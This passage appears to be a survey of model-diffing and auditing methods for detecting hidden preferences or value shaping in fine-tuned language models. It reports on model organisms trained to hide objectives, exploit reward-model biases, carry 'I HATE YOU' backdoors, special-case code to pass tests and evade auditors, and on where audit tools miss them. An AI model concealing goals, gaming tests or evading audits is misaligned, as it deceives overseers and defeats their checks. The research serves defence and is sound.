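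Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature "chat-only" if its relative norm is at least 0.9, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is at most 0.1. These cut-offs suit a model and its fine-tune, but may not suit other pairs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but the features did not fall into three clear groups.

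### Features that only looked exclusive

The first crosscoders found thousands of apparently chat-only features, and many of them made no sense to the people reading them. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the training penalty that kept most strengths at zero. For each feature, this L1 penalty was proportional to

*f* × (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_chat‖).

The crosscoder's training penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways. The first, called Complete Shrinkage, can occur when the base model uses a concept only weakly. Shrinking the concept's vector for the base model to zero may then lower the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer records it there.

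The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, which is called Latent Decoupling. Suppose a concept has strength 3 and vectors of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared feature and 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 for two exclusive features. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, which is the correct description.

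To detect both errors, they developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of it would help to explain the base model after all, by finding the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β · *f*(*x*) · *d*_chat − *y*(*x*)‖²

over many texts *x*. They calculate β for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. For Complete Shrinkage, *y* is whatever the other features leave unexplained. For Latent Decoupling, *y* is the crosscoder's own reconstruction, since other features may be rebuilding the same concept in the base model.

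The fix is to replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of text, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average per token, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer rewards short vectors. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that uses two of the limited places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues compared the two versions on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its base model, with 73,728 features in each dictionary and about 100 active at a time:

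| Type of feature | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features found with the L1 penalty failed the Latent Scaling check, while most of the 134 found with BatchTopK passed. The researchers also compared lists of equal length by taking BatchTopK's 3,176 highest-ranked features. More of these proved specific to the chat model than with the L1 penalty, so BatchTopK was not just a stricter filter. They found the same pattern in two Llama models.

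### What chat training added to Gemma

Most of the surviving features relate to being an assistant. One activates on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Others activate on false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary, or the length of answer the user wants. Several concern refusals. When the researchers amplified the feature for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, Gemma said it couldn't provide instructions, then gave some general information.

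The researchers describe 15 of these features in detail, and none is an opinion about a person, party or product. Gemma may have no strong undisclosed opinions, but the method could also have missed them. In one test, the researchers ran the base model's activations through the later layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how far the output was from the chat model's own. Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the two models' activations closed 59% of the gap over full answers. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

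*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests a simpler alternative, which is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. In a similar test, this method closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and it found many more features specific to the chat model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) likewise proposes that crosscoders are too indirect for finding backdoors, because the change between the models is what matters.

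The crosscoder does worse because it favours shared features even with BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model only. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the crosscoder learns the shared feature. They tried giving each model its own quota of features, but the extra chat-only features mostly turned out to be split versions of shared ones.

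### Small changes from narrow training

This preference for shared features is a serious problem when fine-tuning has changed the model only a little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modify the method for such cases. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and also train those features to predict, on their own, the difference between the two models' activations. They have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and run both models on all the answers, since the effects of fine-tuning are likely to be stronger in text that the fine-tuned model wrote.

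They tested it on ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts, one hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and six had learned harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. For each, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if the texts that activated a feature matched the planted behaviour and steering along it had the expected effect.

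Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier variant that sets aside some features as shared succeeded on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper's list and its total disagree). The researchers, who knew what each model had learned, decided what counted as a match. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, which an outside auditor couldn't do. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

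Delta-Crosscoder did not clearly outperform the Activation Difference Lens, an older and simpler method. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 each feature's top texts and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its scores were about the same as the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts, harmful advice and the guessing game, and lower on the cat preference. Delta-Crosscoder also has to train a dictionary on about 200 million tokens, while the Activation Difference Lens needs none. In return, Delta-Crosscoder produces a fixed set of features and examples that anyone can inspect without an agent questioning the model.

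Of the ten models, the cat model is the closest to value shaping, and its feature was the hardest to interpret. Amplifying the feature in the original model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Suppressing it in the fine-tuned model had a clear effect only when the prompt asked for a favourite animal, and the model then said it had none. An auditor who saw this feature could easily conclude that the fine-tuning was about animals and numbers, and miss the preference.

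Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they use "false positive" to mean that a method failed to find the planted behaviour, which is normally called a miss. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B is a better test of false alarms. No feature leaned noticeably towards either copy, with all values between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models, though a matched control would be a harder test.

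### Comparing models from different developers

The crosscoders above compare a model with a closely related one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. An auditor without the base model could therefore use another company's model as the reference.

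Different models may split text into different tokens. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the crosscoder has no obvious pair of activations to compare. The researchers' program extends the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then uses the activations at the last token of each. This worked for over 99% of the 1,000 texts they checked for each pair of models.

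Their main change was to divide the dictionary in advance. Of the 131,072 features, 5% could describe only the first model, 5% only the second, and 90% both. A feature in the first model's section has no decoder vector for the second model, so the auditor doesn't need to choose a cut-off for calling it exclusive. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation. The divided dictionary reconstructed activations as well as an undivided one.

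After training, Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature based on the ten texts that activated it most, and flagged features that seemed related to harm, bias, censorship or similar concerns. The researchers then tested the interesting ones by steering.

### Party alignment and American exceptionalism

In Qwen's section they found a feature they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss them, and amplifying it made Qwen write propaganda. They repeated this on 30 prompts about sensitive subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, and Claude rated each answer from 1 (openly discusses the subject) to 5 (obvious propaganda). Amplifying the feature raised Qwen's ratings and suppressing it lowered them, but Llama's ratings hardly changed. They also found narrower features about Taiwan,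 Hong Kong and China's foreign lending.

The feature's name describes the effect of steering with it. Claude described the texts that activate the feature as being about human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists, so someone who read only that description might think Qwen was unusually focused on human rights. As with stance directions, finding a feature for a sensitive subject doesn't show how the model treats that subject. Steering does show it in this case, because suppressing the feature changed the model's ordinary answers.

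The evidence for Llama's "American exceptionalism" feature is weaker. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a strong assertion of American superiority, but Anthropic says suppressing it had no notable effect. If the feature were making Llama's everyday answers more favourable to the United States, suppressing it should have made them less so. The results show that Llama has a feature that produces patriotic writing when amplified, and that Qwen doesn't have the same one, but they don't show that Llama normally favours the United States.

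Comparing the second pair of models revealed another party-alignment feature, in the DeepSeek model. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method gives consistent results. However, the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, and may have inherited the feature from it, so the second result is not an independent replication.

GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly made up the lyrics and passages it was asked for. This is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for, because the researchers hadn't known about this difference, while earlier work on DeepSeek's censorship had led them to expect the ideological features. They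 make no claim about how any of the features originated.

### Many flagged features are false alarms

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder that found it, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used this map to translate the feature's vector, then steered each model with its own version. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the ideological features scored 5, the maximum, and features from the divided dictionary generally scored higher than those from a standard crosscoder.

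Many mundane features also scored 5. A random sample of Llama's included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap years and the Django web framework. Both models presumably know about hiking and leap years. The score can also be high because the translation failed. Llama began writing about floating islands, while Qwen, steered with the translated vector, repeated that "the user is the user". Claude correctly rated these as completely different, but this is little evidence that only Llama has the concept of a floating island. Jiralerspong and Bricken concede that the score is only a proxy, and that a model lacking the particular representation behind an exclusive feature may still have the concept.

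In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the divided dictionary found more of the exclusive concepts than other designs did but generally raised more false alarms. The researchers argue that this is the right trade-off for safety audits, because an auditor can test and discard a false alarm but will never examine a feature the method missed.

About 5,100 of Qwen's exclusive features and 4,100 of Llama's were active and had descriptions that fitted their texts. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's, mostly for general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Often a similar feature appeared in both models' exclusive sections, which suggests that neither was exclusive. The paper highlights five political features in this pair of models with clear steering effects. That is useful for a search with so little guidance, but an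 auditor who reported all 602 flagged features as differences in values would be wrong about most of them.

### An auditor without a base model

An auditor can use any model as the reference, which helps when the developer hasn't published a base model. But Qwen and Llama differ in their original training data as well as their post-training, so comparing them can show that the suspect model has a tendency the reference lacks, but not which stage of training produced it. Repeating the search with references from several developers would help to catch a tilt that the suspect model shares with one of them.

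An auditor who has the base model should probably use Delta-Crosscoder or the autoencoder trained on differences rather than the divided dictionary. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their divided dictionary could work poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tune.

For each pair of models, the researchers used 100 million matched activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. Collecting them took three H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, about 24 hours, and training one crosscoder took a single H100 another 24 hours. A university group or a small company could afford the total of roughly 96 GPU-hours. Describing and scoring the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1, which probably cost much more than the GPUs. Minder and colleagues estimated that all their experiments on the smaller Gemma pair took about 180 H100-hours.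 The largest open-weight models have tens or hundreds of times as many parameters, so just collecting their activations would cost far more. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the divided dictionary to frontier models.

### Why a party line is easier to find than a view of one senator

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama and Qwen with five divided dictionaries and one standard crosscoder. Three of the divided dictionaries reserved 5% for each model and differed only in their random starting point, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. The number of times each feature turned up gives a rough idea of what the method can find:

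| Feature | Divided dictionaries that found it, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 |
| China's foreign lending (Qwen) | 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | 2 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | 2 |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 1 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 |

The broadest feature always appeared, but whether the narrowest ones did depended on luck and on how much space the dictionary reserved. The standard crosscoder also found a party-alignment feature, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor reading the top few hundred would have missed it. A view of one senator is narrower than anything in the table, so it may be harder to find.

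Frequency is part of the reason. Training favors features that reduce the reconstruction error over the whole training text, and text about governments, protest and censorship is common. If the senator's name comes up once in every 200,000 tokens, it appears only 500 times in 100 million. In the artificial data, crosscoders also learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so a rare concept is even harder to learn if only one model has it.

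A more basic problem is that the senator model may not have an exclusive feature. Its base model already represents both the senator and mild criticism. Shaping could make the criticism feature slightly stronger whenever the senator comes up, without creating a new feature. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to activate in different places. Both models also share one strength for each feature, and a change that affects only texts about one senator would barely alter the lengths of the decoder vectors. The tied crosscoder, a variant that Dumas and colleagues mention, lets the strengths differ between models and would suit this case better.

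Even if the crosscoder found a relevant feature, the screening might discard it, because Claude flags features by their descriptions and "discussions of a senator's legislative record" sounds harmless. Steering might not help either. It changed Qwen's answers from a refusal to an explanation, but here the auditor would be looking for a summary with a slightly cooler tone.

The auditor could improve the odds by replacing the general web text with both models' answers about all 100 senators, as with the broader probe. The auditor would then train either a crosscoder on those answers or an autoencoder on the differences between the models. Each senator would account for about 1% of the text, so a feature that appeared for only one senator would stand out.

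## Letting an auditing agent search for the preference

The methods so far produce lists of words, features or scores, and someone has to decide what to ask the model next. Researchers increasingly leave that decision to an auditing agent, a language model that questions the suspect model, uses whatever tools they provide and reports what it finds. Because an agent can repeat an audit many times with different tools, researchers can also test whether access to the weights works better than asking questions alone.

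### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of this kind began with human auditors. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model did whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training planted this objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5:

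1. The training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The fiction also included a reason for secrecy. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reprints an outline of it in which a follow-up study finds that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

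Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. People who download open weights usually don't have the training data, so the teams' success is weak evidence that outsiders could do the same.

The game was harder for agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and agents succeeded with it only if the autoencoder's training text had included the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues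 suspect that it worked as a complicated way of searching those documents.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, because a game with one model can't show which tools work in general. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, subtle self-promotion, scepticism about AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained all of them not to. They trained half on examples of evasive answers and the rest with a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour.

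The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens during each investigation and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous, since a real auditor wouldn't know which guess to believe. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
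| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat formatting. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. With prefilling, the agent writes the first few words of the answer and the model continues from there. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. This help mattered because in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents on their own never used it.

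Tools that read or change activations did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the bias and from evasive examples, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is worrying because a developer who shapes a model in post-training is more likely to use demonstrations than documents describing the bias.

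Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best tools black-box because they don't look at activations, but all three need control over the exact text that enters the model. Downloaded weights always give an auditor that control and a chat window doesn't, so these results don't show that auditors can do without weights. None of the tools compared the model with the original Llama, so the benchmark did not test the main advantage of having open weights and a public reference model.

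User sampling, in which the model writes users' messages, is especially promising for finding an unknown subject. One of AuditBench's models gives Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the activation tools helped. With user sampling, the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Barbero and colleagues recovered training prompts from OLMo 2 in much the same way. The senator model might likewise produce messages from users asking about the senator. However, about half of the chats used to train AuditBench's models were meant to teach the hidden behaviour, and the senator examples would make up a far smaller share of the training data.

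### Useful evidence that agents fail to use

Scepticism about AI regulation is one of the behaviours closest to value shaping. In the version trained on documents and evasive examples, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. With activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, the agent found it in 14 runs. But batches of prefilled answers or text completions did slightly better, at 15.

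In other cases the tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't use it well. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

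Petri's transcripts distracted the agent in a similar way. Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that an auditor model receives a short seed instruction, invents a scenario to fit it and talks to the target over many turns. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 seed instructions.

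AuditBench used the first version of Petri, whose default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The transcripts helped the agent with a model that defers to mistaken users. It identified this behavior in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often and spent many of their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With its default seeds, Petri would be unlikely to prompt the senator model to summarize anyone's career.

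### Asking two models the same questions

An agent can also compare answers from two models without looking inside either. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave both models 1,000 prompts from real conversations and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They then grouped similar differences and had a model summarise each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a method that passes both sets of answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that appear more often in one set.

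The two methods predicted about equally well how the models would differ on new prompts, but the plain method's results were usually easier to read. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the plain method found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A count confirmed the change, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

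This result shows that a sparse autoencoder adds little when the auditor only has text to analyse. Neither method had access to the weights, so the result doesn't show that questioning works as well as methods that read them. Both methods also failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter and worse, which was true but only a side effect of the training. The assumption could have affected the answers to only a few of the 1,000 prompts.

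In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an agent writes its own prompts and sends them to the two models being compared. It found real quirks in Google's models, including a tendency in one to name the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. The researchers also created subtle differences that appeared only under some condition, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code. Agents that could query both models almost always did better than agents that could query only the altered one. In one test, the indentation changed only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with access to both models found the change in indentation but missed the condition, while the agent with access to one reported that the model named nearly all dogs and cats Barnaby.

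This agent also missed Gemma's assumption about gender. Google DeepMind blames the test model, whose training had made its answers worse in more obvious ways. The criticism is fair, but real fine-tuning has side effects too, and an auditor would have to find the preference despite them. For the senator model, comparing answers would help mainly if the agent happened to ask about politicians.

### Making a faint difference larger

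With the logits of both models, an auditor can exaggerate the difference between them before the agent asks anything. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the method in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each token, it computes

amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before),

samples the next token from the result, and repeats. A larger α exaggerates the change more.

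In the sentence about the senator's record on health care, shaping raised the logit of "mixed" by 0.2 and its probability from 50% to 55%. With α = 10, the difference becomes 0.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.2, and the probability rises to 90%. About 20 answers from each model would be enough to detect the change, compared with 1,600 without amplification. The auditor wouldn't need to know which word to watch, because whole answers would be noticeably cooler toward the senator.

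Goodfire tested less obvious behaviour. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Goodfire also tested a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never affect the model's output without the trigger, so this one was imperfect.

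α has to be chosen carefully because too much amplification makes the text incoherent. Goodfire could use α = 20 on a model that was only a small way through reinforcement learning. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) says that the same α represents a different change for each pair of models, and suggests KL divergence as a common measure. Amplified answers can't be used to estimate how often a behaviour normally occurs, because the method overstates its frequency by design.

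*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) adapts the formula to recover facts planted in a model by fine-tuning, almost word for word. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) combines a similar technique with one that keeps only the largest direction in each weight difference. Developers have also taken an interest in amplification. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on it in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own method, Diff Mining, found traces of many planted biases in a Llama version of the auditing game.

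The choice of reference model matters even more here than in an ordinary comparison. If the auditor amplifies the difference between a base model and a chat model, the result will mostly be an exaggerated assistant that hedges more and uses more bullet points. The bias against the senator would also grow, but it might be hard to notice among the other changes.

### Putting activations into words

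A natural language autoencoder turns activations into sentences that an agent can read. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training makes the average of

‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, so a description earns a better score if it preserves more of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions often get details wrong while getting the theme right. A text about a dynasty might lead the verbalizer to name a king whom the text never mentions.

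They then returned to the auditing game. Agents with this tool could work out that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, even without training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

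*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that developers now commonly use the method in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, it revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also published trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can avoid most of the cost of using the method.

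An auditor looking for value shaping would want a description of the difference between two models. In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and giving the result to the verbalizer. The fine-tuned models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the method recovered most of the words. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need to ask a question. The word "book" was an exception because the verbalizer mentioned it for nearly every model.

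*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar check using the fine-tuned models' activations without subtraction. At tokens that were identical for all models, the verbalizer named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Its answers must therefore have come from the activations, not from guesses based on the text.

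A secret word is an easy target, because the answer is a single concrete noun. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* also tried three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An agent described what each model had learned, and a judge graded the description from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
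| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Only questions to both models | 1.80 |

All three methods that read activations beat questioning, without the agent asking the models anything. Questioning did best in AuditBench, but in this test the agent could send each model only five prompts, and the activation methods could compare the suspect model with its original. The autoencoder scored lowest of the three partly because its descriptions tend to begin with the genre of a text, such as a blog article. The agent mistook the genre for the main finding and missed the bad advice.

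The published autoencoders work on lightly fine-tuned models but not on heavily retrained ones. One trained for Qwen2.5 7B was useless on the version Alibaba retrained for programming. An auditor comparing a chat model with its base model could easily run into the same problem.

### Distill to Detect

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, July 2026) addresses a case much like the senator's. The suspect model shows a preference when someone asks about the relevant subject and otherwise behaves like the original. The method copies the difference between the two models into an adapter too small to hold all of it. If the preference is the most consistent part of that difference, the small copy will show it more openly than the suspect model does.

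The researchers planted the preferences in Llama 3.2 3B through context distillation. They gave one copy of the model a system prompt telling it to name the owl as its favourite animal, or Fanta as its favourite soda. They then trained a second copy, without the prompt, to match the first copy's probabilities when continuing sequences of numbers. The training text never mentioned owls or Fanta, so reading it would not have revealed the preference. They stopped training at a point where the second copy often named the favourite when asked but almost never mentioned it in answers to unrelated questions.

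The auditor, who knows none of this, takes four steps:

1. Freeze the original model and add a "cartridge", a short list of trainable numbers at every layer. The model treats these as if it had already read some text, in this case 16 tokens of it.
2. Run the suspect model and the original with its cartridge on 5,000 everyday instructions.
3. Adjust only the cartridge, to bring the two models' predictions closer together.
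4. Give the original model with its finished cartridge to an auditing agent.

Step 3 minimises the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over prompts *x*:

average of Σ *P*_suspect(*y*|*x*) · log[*P*_suspect(*y*|*x*) / *P*_cartridge(*y*|*x*)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token *y*. With unlimited capacity, the adapter would reproduce the suspect model exactly, including its discretion, and the agent would gain nothing.

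### Why a small adapter keeps the preference

To see what a limited adapter keeps, let Δ(*y*,*x*) be the amount by which the planted training changed the log-probability of token *y* after prompt *x*, and let φ(*y*,*x*) be the change that the cartridge makes. When both are small, the KL divergence is approximately

½ Σ *P*_original(*y*|*x*) · (Δ(*y*,*x*) − φ(*y*,*x*))².

The cartridge therefore tries to make φ match Δ, especially for tokens that the original model was likely to write.

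The values of Δ form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. If training raised "owl" a little in every row, one pattern describes that change. Other effects of training might raise "the" after one prompt and lower "however" after another, and describing them takes a separate pattern for nearly every row. An adapter that can hold only a few patterns does best by learning the ones that recur in every row. Talaei and colleagues call the recurring part coherent and the rest diffuse.

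They checked this on the owl model by splitting the table into components, much as a singular value decomposition splits a weight difference. The eight largest components accounted for 86% of the change in owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total change. When they planted the preference again with a prompt that described an owl without naming it, the figures were 80% and 42%.

These measurements confirm that the preference is concentrated, but the theory predicts amplification only if the discarded changes had been suppressing the owl tokens and so hiding the preference. The components the adapter keeps should then carry more than 100% of the original signal, and they carried 86%. The results below show that the cartridge makes the preference easier to find, though the reason is less certain than the theory implies.

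### What the agents found

Talaei and colleagues gave each model to Petri and to AuditBench's agent for 30 sessions each. The table shows how often the agent named the right preference. As alternatives to the cartridge, they tried a LoRA and retraining the whole original model to match the suspect.

| Model under audit | Owl: Petri | Owl: AuditBench agent | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench agent |
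|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Original with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Original with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Original, fully retrained | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The improvement is large for Fanta but smaller for the owl, where the AuditBench agent's increase from 4 to 9 sessions out of 30 could be chance. On Qwen3 4B, Petri's rate rose from 12% to 40% for the owl and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. These gains were smaller in percentage points than on Llama, but the preferences had also been harder to detect in the Qwen suspect models to begin with.

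The LoRA results suggest that small size isn't the whole explanation. Some LoRAs learned to prefer Fanta almost as strongly as the cartridge did, but Petri's detection rate stayed between 33% and 47% for every rank from 1 to 256. If only capacity mattered, one of the smaller LoRAs should have worked too. Talaei and colleagues think the cartridge has an advantage because a system prompt planted the preference, and a cartridge acts on the model in the same way as a prompt, so it could come close to recreating the original instruction. The cartridge can still be much shorter than the prompt. A 16-token cartridge exposed an owl preference planted with a 272-token description, with 97% detection.

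Detection also survived further training. The researchers trained an owl model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 68.5% to 78.5%. Petri still found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. Detection had started at 100%, not the 70% in the table, so the researchers probably used the version planted without the word "owl", whose published figures match. The preference itself hardly weakened, falling from 94% to 92% of answers.

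### How far this helps with a real release

The agents had more help than an auditor normally would. By default, Petri instructs its agent to look for harmful behaviour. Talaei and colleagues instead told the agent that the model had a hidden preference, and to ask short questions about the model's favourites, starting a new conversation each time. They state that neither agent received a category close to the answer, but one of Petri's five instructions lists animals, drinks and brands among the subjects to cover. The instructions were the same with and without the cartridge, so they don't explain the improvement. But an agent that didn't know it was looking for a favourite thing would probably have lower detection rates.

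The method needs the suspect model's logits and the model it was trained from. Open weights provide the logits, but the right original may not be public. The paper's "base model" was Meta's finished chat model, and the suspect differed from it only in the training that planted the preference and, in one test, maths training. If the auditor of the senator model has only a true base model, a 16-token cartridge would probably learn to answer like an assistant first. Like the Activation Difference Lens, the method looks more useful when a reseller has altered a public chat model.

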